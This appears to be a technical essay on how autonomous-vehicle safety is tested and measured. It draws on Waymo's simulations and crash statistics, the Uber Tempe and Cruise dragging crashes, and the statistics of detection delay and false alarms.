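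In Waymo's simulations, the initiator was the road user whose unexpected action led to the crash, and the responder was the one who had to react. Waymo's software replaced one driver at a time, 52 initiators and 39 responders in all.

Replacing the original driver with Waymo's software can change when the car reaches the point of collision. Suppose the original driver approached a junction at 65 miles per hour where the limit was 45. From 200 metres away, a car that keeps to the limit arrives three seconds later, when the other vehicle may have gone. The software would then get credit for avoiding a crash it never faced. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the starting time so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also started Waymo's car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.

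| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged collisions, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left across its path. The car's speed at impact fell from 51 to 29 miles per hour in one of these, but only from 43 to 35 in another.

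In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, but this result is less impressive than it looks. According to the paper, 13 of those drivers had run a red light, and another ten had drifted out of their lane or lost control. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not cause those crashes. Waymo (2021) attributed the result to "consistent, competent driving" and following the rules of the road.

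The responder results are better evidence of how the software handles danger. In 20 of the 32 avoided collisions, it slowed or moved aside early enough to need no hard braking or swerving. But there were only 39 cases, so if they were a random sample of such crashes, the true share avoided could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds to nine tenths. The results also come from the February 2021 software on dry roads, and Waymo has changed its software many times since.

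### What the reconstructions leave out

The other road user in these simulations followed a fixed path and never reacted to Waymo's car. Scanlon and colleagues consider this conservative, because people often brake before a crash. But a fixed path can also make the task easier, since a driver who panics and stops halfway through a turn is harder to avoid than one who keeps going. The hesitant pedestrian on the California test track caused trouble for this reason. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a sudden stop could not cause a crash with an uninvolved car behind.

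Scanlon and colleagues also made only one reconstruction of each crash, except where they tried several timings for a traffic light. At 45 miles per hour a car covers 10 metres in half a second, so a small error in when the other driver began to turn can determine whether the cars collide. They acknowledge that the software only narrowly avoided some collisions at junctions. They ran every case five times and reported the worst result, but the five runs hardly differed. This shows that the simulator was repeatable, but not whether the reconstruction was right.

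The most serious problem is that the set contains only encounters in which a human driver had already failed. Suppose drivers A and B are equally safe. Both face the same 10,000 dangerous encounters, and each crashes in 100 of them, independently of the other. If a researcher replays A's 100 crashes with B at the wheel, B crashes in only about one and seems to prevent 99%. Replaying B's crashes with A at the wheel makes A look just as superior.

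Real drivers' failures overlap more than this, so the effect on Waymo's figures was probably smaller. The share of crashes avoided still cannot measure how much safer the software is, because the set leaves out encounters that people handle easily and the software does not. Scanlon and colleagues warn that an automated car may fail in ways people do not and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of safety.

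### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Many of the original drivers were drunk, and some may have been distracted, so they set a low standard for the software to beat. A 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). No real driver matches this model, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

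The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until the evidence of danger is complete. Waymo fitted a and b to recordings of people in crashes and near misses. A car that shoots out of a side street has a short ramp-up time, so the model reacts sooner than it does to one that creeps out. Once it reacts, it reaches full braking of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulated braking while swerving to either side, and gave the model credit for the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose at once.

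Of the 39 responder cases, three were the unavoidable rear-end collisions, and early, gentle action had prevented a collision in another 20. The remaining 16 were emergencies in which the two could be compared.

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence, because if the software and the model were equally good, both cases would favor Waymo by chance a quarter of the time. The injury estimates are stronger evidence. The software had the lower injury risk in all six cases in which the model crashed, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. But all six involved a vehicle turning left, so they provide little evidence about other emergencies. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six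 cases, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

Waymo's software drives the car until the emergency begins, and the comparison covers only what happens from then on. The model takes over at the speed and position the software has chosen. If the software drives into a situation that a careful person would have avoided, the model starts in that same situation, so the benchmark does not detect the mistake.

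### Thirteen thousand emergencies

Waymo uses the same benchmark to help decide whether new software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios prepared for San Francisco and Phoenix. Engineers based them on crash records, recorded driving and staged encounters on a test track. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry.

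Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups. In each group, the software had to do at least as well as the model of an attentive driver, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo made the test harder by having the model react faster. The software passed, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts for the software or the model.

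In one group of simulated tests, the benchmark shifted when the software changed. A new version braked for a crossing pedestrian where the old one had driven closely past, and it had more collisions as a result. The change also altered when the attentive-driver model, used as the benchmark, reacted. The model had more collisions too, so the new version still passed. Kusano and colleagues judged its behaviour more cautious, and they may well be right, but a fixed benchmark would have shown a decline.

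Kusano and colleagues decided against an adversarial search here because engineers can't easily tell whether a new version of the software is better than the last if each version faces different scenarios. They say other parts of Waymo's testing look for unknown failures. But if developers repeatedly test against a fixed set of scenarios, the software may improve on those without improving elsewhere.

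Waymo measured one gap in the scenario set using road tests in which a safety driver had taken control. Engineers simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. About a quarter of these (106) were of kinds missing from the set, and almost half of the missing ones involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways. The engineers added the missing kinds, but the set could still lack scenarios that occur in another city or on another type of road.

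To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies before each launch. One requirement was that the simulator produce at least as many collisions as the track. This guards against a simulator that produces too few collisions overall, but it compares only totals. A simulator that produced five collisions that did not happen on the track and missed four that did would pass despite nine errors. A count of matching outcomes, like the one from the California track, would reveal those errors. The check also did not cover collisions between cars at speed, because only dummies of pedestrians and cyclists can be hit safely.

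### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and publishes the difference between that estimate and its own crash count. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure for injuries of any severity. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages and differences.

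| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo (2026) includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from crash records, and the company also publishes data files for a version of these rates adjusted to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters because a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb.

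The evidence on injuries is strong. Even in the serious category, with only about three crashes, the reduction is too large to put down to chance. If the human estimate is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In an independent comparison over roughly 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's record in Austin seems to have been less favourable, judging by CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

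At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in the RAND calculation, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would only have come close to showing, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. But in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo car did not cause the crash, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. One death in 271 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.75 per 100 million.

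Waymo's serious-injury figure includes deaths, but a large fall in that figure does not necessarily mean that deaths fell as much. Severe crashes may have different causes from less severe ones, such as high speed. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars had driven only on mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, so it cannot show how safe its cars are on freeways.

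### School buses and closed freeways

In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations. Waymo changed its software and in December recalled about 3,000 cars, which meant updating the software across the whole fleet. The district reported further violations after the change.

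Waymo next recalled robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reports more than a dozen such incidents by June 2026. Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company paused freeway rides and updated the software. TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026) puts the recall at 3,871 vehicles.

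The problem came back, and on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Nine days later it announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its cars. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

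Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the freeway recall came about because robotaxis entered closed lanes 11 times. Waymo's filing with NHTSA contained no final fix, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

It is not publicly clear which of these situations, if any, Waymo had simulated beforehand. Its detailed account of collision testing dates from 2022, when its passenger service did not use freeways. But even if those tests had included a school bus or a closed ramp, they could have missed the failures, because they counted a run as a failure only if there was a collision. A car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anything would not have counted. The attentive-driver model would not have helped, because it reacts only to an imminent collision.

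A different safety property would have caught them. The rule "the car must never pass a school bus that is showing its stop signal" is precise enough for a computer to check. So is "the car must never enter a closed lane", if the simulator records which lanes are closed. A search could then vary the position of the cones, the wording of the signs and the angle of the bus, but someone would still have to think of each rule first. Police hand signals are harder to test because officers gesture in different ways and the simulator has to reproduce what the cameras would pick up.

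### Simulators that learn from recordings

Waymo hopes that a newer kind of simulator, called a learned world model, will produce more of these unusual scenes. Engineers traditionally built a simulator from separate parts, such as equations for the car's motion, a map, and models of its sensors. A learned world model replaces most of these parts with a neural network trained on recordings. The network predicts the next sensor data from the last few moments of sensor data and the car's next action. The program builds a simulated drive by repeatedly feeding each prediction back into the network to make the next one.

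In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. According to Waymo, its model produces matching camera images and laser-scanner data, and engineers can change a scene by describing what they want. Waymo says the model can simulate events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, because Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos.

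That would be a real advance over replaying old drives, in which other cars cannot respond and the weather cannot change. However, the network has the least data on the events for which engineers most need it. Videos of tornadoes exist, but ordinary video contains no laser-scanner data, so the network has to infer what a scanner would detect in a tornado mainly from scans of normal streets. The result may look convincing to a person and still differ from reality in ways that affect the software. Engineers cannot check it against a recording, because they are using the model for events they have not recorded.

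Other learned generators show this weakness in crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares generated crashes with real ones. Real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, but in crashes from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other driver mostly kept accelerating into the collision. CrashSim, the paper's own method, reproduces the braking better. These findings do not cover Waymo's model.

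An invented scene is still useful for falsification, because engineers can examine any crash in it and try to stage something similar on a track. Passing the test is little evidence of safety until someone shows that the scene is accurate. Kusano and colleagues similarly warned in 2022 that heavy use of synthetic scenarios requires validated sensor simulation.

### Who can check the evidence

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready. Waymo can also point out that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and that delaying them until every unusual failure is eliminated would leave more of the driving to people.

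Critics focus on how much of this outsiders can verify. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's crash data incomplete. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The simulations are even harder to check because Waymo owns the software, the simulator and most of the scenarios. Sifakis's objection that simulated mileage means little without a stated relation to real driving also applies here.

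I think the critics' case on injuries has weakened, because the gap is large and an insurance-funded group also found one. Their case against the simulations is stronger. The 92% of fatal collisions avoided in simulation in 2021 and the 95% reduction in serious crashes on the road measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the simulator was accurate. The 92% comes from replaying crashes that people had caused, using older software that took the place of the driver who initiated the crash in more than half of the replays. The 95% covers all serious crashes in five areas, including any that Waymo's cars caused.

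A fairer test would be for Waymo to publish, before releasing a new version, the rate of each type of crash its simulator predicts per million miles, and then compare those predictions with the road record. Injury crashes are now frequent enough for this. At the rate in the table, the fleet has about seven every ten million miles, so a few tens of millions of miles would be enough to detect an error of a factor of two in the predicted total. The same check for deaths would take billions of miles.

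## Crashes in Tempe and San Francisco: measuring time to detect and time to recover

Investigators have published timelines of two crashes, which show how much time the software had before each collision and how it used that time. Crash counts like Waymo's do not include this information. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its radar had detected 5.6 seconds earlier. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

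### Four moments on the clock

A timeline of a failure has four important moments. Call them t₀, when the fault or hazard begins; t₁, when the system or its supervisor registers it; t₂, when the response starts; and t₃, when the system is back in a safe state. In these terms, the two times introduced with the wet-road example are

time to detect = t₁ − t₀,

time to recover = t₃ − t₁.

Any wait between t₁ and t₂, like the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to ACAS X, counts towards the time to recover.

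ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, limits how long detection and recovery may take together. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect a fault plus the time to react and reach a safe state must be less than the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the hazardous event it would cause. Suppose a steering motor starts pulling to one side and the car would leave its lane 400 milliseconds later. If the software takes 150 milliseconds to detect the fault, it has less than 250 milliseconds left to switch the motor off.

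Engineers do not agree on when to start and stop timing. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that they can record definitively when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) ends the fault tolerant time interval when a safety goal is violated, and says the standard gives very little guidance on how to divide the interval up. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), a paper on computer chips for spacecraft, describes the interval as the sum of the times needed to detect the fault, respond and restore safe operation. No system could exceed an interval defined this way, because it measures the time the system needs rather than the time available.

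The end of recovery is just as uncertain. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) counts recovery as complete when the system reaches a "controlled state" agreed in advance for the customer's use. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found inconsistent definitions of a safe state in three standards documents. One document equates it with a minimal risk condition, a state meant to reduce the risk of harm when a vehicle cannot complete its trip. The paper itself defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, and adds that judging this often requires looking at neighbouring systems too.

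ISO 26262 also measures time from a fault inside the vehicle. The Uber car recorded no sensor or system failure on its last trip, and investigators found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. In both cases the software worked as built, and the danger came from what its designers had not provided for. For crashes like these, time to detect and time to recover have to be measured from when the hazard appears on the road.

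### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 travelling at about 44 miles per hour at night, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

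| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
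| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

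At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the object as stationary and planned to steer to the right of it. Three tenths of a second later, it predicted that the object would be directly in the car's path. Steering around it was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

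### How much time the car really had

At about 19.4 metres per second, the car would cover about 109 metres in 5.6 seconds. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software could apply, takes v²/(2a), or about 27 metres. The car therefore had about 82 metres, or 4.2 seconds, to begin braking.

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the stopping distance grows from 27 to about 40 metres. Even so, when the radar first detected her, the software still had about three and a half seconds before it needed to start braking.

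The car was about 22 metres from her when the software registered the emergency. If the software had started braking at once within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Braking that hard immediately, it would have stopped about a metre and a half short, but a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin. Removing the one-second suppression, which has drawn much of the criticism, would probably not have prevented the collision on its own. More time was lost in the 4.4 seconds between the first radar detection and the point when the software registered the emergency.

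Because of those 4.4 seconds, a tester could easily record the wrong time to detect. The time was close to zero if detection means that a sensor registers an object. But the software took 2.7 seconds to recognize the hazard if the hazard began when the pedestrian entered the nearer through lane, about 3.9 seconds before impact. A useful definition of t₁ has to require that the software register the danger, such as a predicted path that crosses the car's own.

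The start of the response is also easy to misidentify. The car slowed from 44 to 39 miles per hour in the last two and a half seconds before impact because, NTSB found, the software was preparing for a planned right turn at the next junction. A tester who measured t₂ by the first drop in speed would have mistaken this slowing for a response to the pedestrian.

### The operator as a backup

Uber relied on the operator to handle what the software could not. She looked down six seconds before impact, towards where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact, started to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The software did not warn her when it began suppressing the brakes, so the first alert came when she was already looking at the road.

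The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and stop the car. It appears to have reached these figures by subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to brake from the time to impact. This understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer than an unbraked one to cover the same distance. Calculating from distances instead gives about 2.7 to 4.3 seconds.

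Even so, most operators might not have reacted in time. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one. Its test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times, and the board cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. A tester who assumes a fixed reaction time for the human backup leaves out this effect, which the next section discusses in airline pilots.

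### Re-running the crash

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had switched them off because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Uber also simulated the crash, using its software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

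Both companies were testing their own products against a crash they already knew about, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. Volvo's result has some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

An adversarial search could have found the danger earlier, since a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is easy to simulate. But Uber's software could predict such a crossing from the pedestrian's movement if it classified her correctly throughout, so it could have passed the test in a simulator that supplied the correct classification, as simpler ones do. The failure depended on the perception system repeatedly changing its classification of her, so the search would have needed to simulate the sensor data or inject changing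 classifications directly.

### San Francisco: a stop, then twenty feet

In the San Francisco crash, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, analysed what followed, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report with California's utilities regulator. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

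| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software sends the first commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final rest |

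The software detected the collision but misjudged which part of the car was hit. It inferred the point of impact from the other object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there if it had identified a frontal collision with a person.

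The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not track them or classify them as part of a person.

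A different safeguard ended the dragging. The software never registered that a person was under the car. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, a mismatch it treated as a vehicle malfunction serious enough to stop for.

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but its own figures make this hard to accept. It calculated that a braking command up to 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the pedestrian, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before contact. That left about 1.3 seconds to react, which is a long time for a computer, though a human driver typically takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the robotaxi had several possible ways to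 avoid the impact. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the published technical analysis is heavily redacted, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society noted (Stanford CIS, 2024).

### When faster recovery is worse

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the dragging resulted from an action designed to improve safety. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, out of the way of traffic, and is sensible after most minor collisions.

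A tester who stopped the clock when the car first came to rest would record a time to recover of 1.78 seconds, and one who waited for the final rest would record 8.8 seconds. Neither figure shows that the car injured the woman further between the two stops. If the car had pulled over twice as fast, the second figure would have improved, but the dragging would have been more violent. If the car had stayed where it first stopped and waited an hour for help, it would not have dragged her, but a tester who required it to leave the traffic lane would have recorded a terrible time to recover.

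Time to recover should therefore count only if the car reaches a state without unreasonable risk and does no further harm on the way. After a collision with a person, this might mean that the car must not move until someone or something has confirmed that nobody is underneath or directly in front of it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests waiting for remote confirmation, which would have prevented the dragging. Waiting could also cause harm if the car blocks an ambulance or sits on a railway crossing, so the rule would need exceptions.

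Time to detect also applies to Cruise's human supervisors. According to notes of interviews with its remote assistance contractors, one saw the car already pulling over and another heard the bumps. The lawyers who investigated for Cruise could not interview these contractors to confirm these accounts. Cruise's engineers first shared news of the dragging widely at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

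A simulation that ends at the first collision could not have found this failure, because it would have ended 1.83 seconds before the car moved off. To test recovery, the simulator has to keep running after the impact and model a body under a car well enough to reproduce what the sensors and wheels would register.

### Measuring both times in simulation

After a road crash, investigators have to work out t₀, but in a simulator the tester can choose it through fault injection, which means introducing a fault at a known moment. The fault might be a frozen camera image, a missing patch of lidar data or a brake command that arrives late. The simulator then records, on the same clock, when the software registers the fault, begins to respond and reaches a safe state.

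Testers should inject the fault at a different moment in each run, because a camera that freezes for a second on an empty road does no harm, while the same freeze as a pedestrian steps out can kill. An adversarial search can look for the worst moment, but a tester who wants the ordinary distribution of delays has to choose the moments at random. Testers should also repeat each run with the same traffic and no fault. Any alarm in the fault-free run is false, and without that comparison, software that sounded an alarm every few seconds would appear to detect every fault.

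For a hazard without a fault, as in Tempe, the tester can define t₀ as the moment when the pedestrian's course first conflicts with the car's, because the simulator tracks both. The tester has to choose this definition before the runs to avoid the temptation to pick the one that gives the shortest delay.

Some runs will end without any detection, and these are the most important. Suppose a tester injects the same fault in ten runs, and the car can tolerate that fault for one second. The software detects the fault in seven runs, after 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 seconds. One run ends after 0.6 seconds because the recorded traffic runs out, and two reach the five-second limit with no detection. At least three of the ten runs missed the one-second deadline, but the average of the seven detections is 0.56 seconds, which would make the software look safe.

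A survival curve uses all ten runs. Medical researchers developed such curves for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here the curve S(t) gives the estimated probability that the fault is still undetected t seconds after it began. The standard estimate, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all detection times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of runs with a detection at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still running without a detection just before it.

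| Time (s) | Still undetected just before | Detections | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The estimate includes the run that ended at 0.6 seconds only up to that point, so the number of runs still being counted falls from six to four instead of five. The estimated chance of missing a one-second deadline is 37.5%. The curve levels off at 25%, the estimated share of faults that the software does not detect within five seconds.

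This method assumes that a run which ends early would otherwise have gone like the rest. That is reasonable when the run ends because the recorded traffic ran out, but not when it ends in a crash, which may have happened because the software was slow. A crashed run should stay in the count as undetected. If the run that ended at 0.6 seconds had been a crash, the curve would level off at 30% instead.

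The slow end of the distribution matters more than the average, because late detections cause the accidents. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes a set of experiments in which the driving software never fails if it detects a hazard correctly and in time. Perception fails for one hazard in 10,000, and the driving software then fails in either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those cases. At the first rate, about one hazard in ten million leads to a failure. But Uber's software was designed not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable. If late detection always led to a crash, the figure would be one in 10,000, and a faster average detection time alone would not change it.

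Ten runs provide little evidence about such rare events. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3,000 random runs with no late detection to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 1,000 has a late detection. The tester should also report the total time from onset to safe state for each run, because time to recover can be measured only when the software detects the fault. Software that misses the hardest faults can therefore have a shorter average recovery time than software that detects them but recovers slowly.

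### The price of fewer false alarms

Uber's one-second wait was a crude way to reduce false alarms. Any system that monitors noisy data must either respond at the first suspicious reading and often be wrong, or wait for more evidence and respond late. In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how much delay is unavoidable even with the best method.

Suppose a monitor receives one reading at a time. Before a fault, the readings follow a probability distribution p₀, and after it they follow p₁. For each reading x, the monitor calculates ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), which is positive if the reading is more typical of the fault and negative if it is more typical of normal operation. The monitor keeps a running total of these values, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold.

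Two quantities determine the delay. The first, γ, is the average number of readings between false alarms when nothing is wrong. The second, I, is the average amount that each reading adds to the total once the fault has begun. If the readings are ordinary bell-curve noise and the fault shifts their average by one standard deviation, I is 0.5. To keep false alarms γ readings apart, the threshold has to be about ln γ, and the total climbs towards it by I per reading. The delay is therefore roughly

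ln(γ)/I readings.

Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can do much better in the worst case. With γ = 10⁶ and I = 0.5, the delay is 13.8/0.5, or about 28 readings. A sensor that takes ten readings a second would collect them in 2.8 seconds, during which the Uber car would have travelled about 54 metres.

A million readings at that rate take about 28 hours of driving, so this monitor would give roughly one false alarm in that time. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have one about every 100 seconds. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 seconds to the delay, because the logarithm grows slowly, but that is longer than the time between the Uber software detecting an emergency and the impact. Better evidence helps more, since doubling I halves the delay.

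The formula assumes that each reading adds independent information and that the designer knows what the fault looks like. Taking 100 readings a second would not cut the delay to 0.28 seconds if successive camera images were nearly identical. Waiting longer would not have helped the Uber software much either, because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed the classification.

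After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait, let braking force build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, where a car needs only about a third of the distance to stop and the software can wait longer for better evidence.

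### Monitors that predict failures

A newer approach is to warn of a failure before it happens. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) reviews monitors that run alongside the driving software and estimate whether it can handle what its camera shows. SelfOracle, from 2020, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the network is trained on images of normal driving, it reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately. The monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. In tests, it predicted 76% of failures six to nine seconds ahead.

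That is longer than the Uber car had, but the comparison is too favourable to the monitor. The monitor detects conditions that the driving software has not learned to handle, such as unusual weather, and these often last for a while. The pedestrian in Tempe became visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, so a monitor using that video could not have warned about her any earlier.

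SelfOracle's threshold also corresponded to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a monitor making one judgement a second would give 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving, although many would come in clusters. The monitor in the Lorden example, also making one judgement a second, would give a false alarm about every eleven and a half days.

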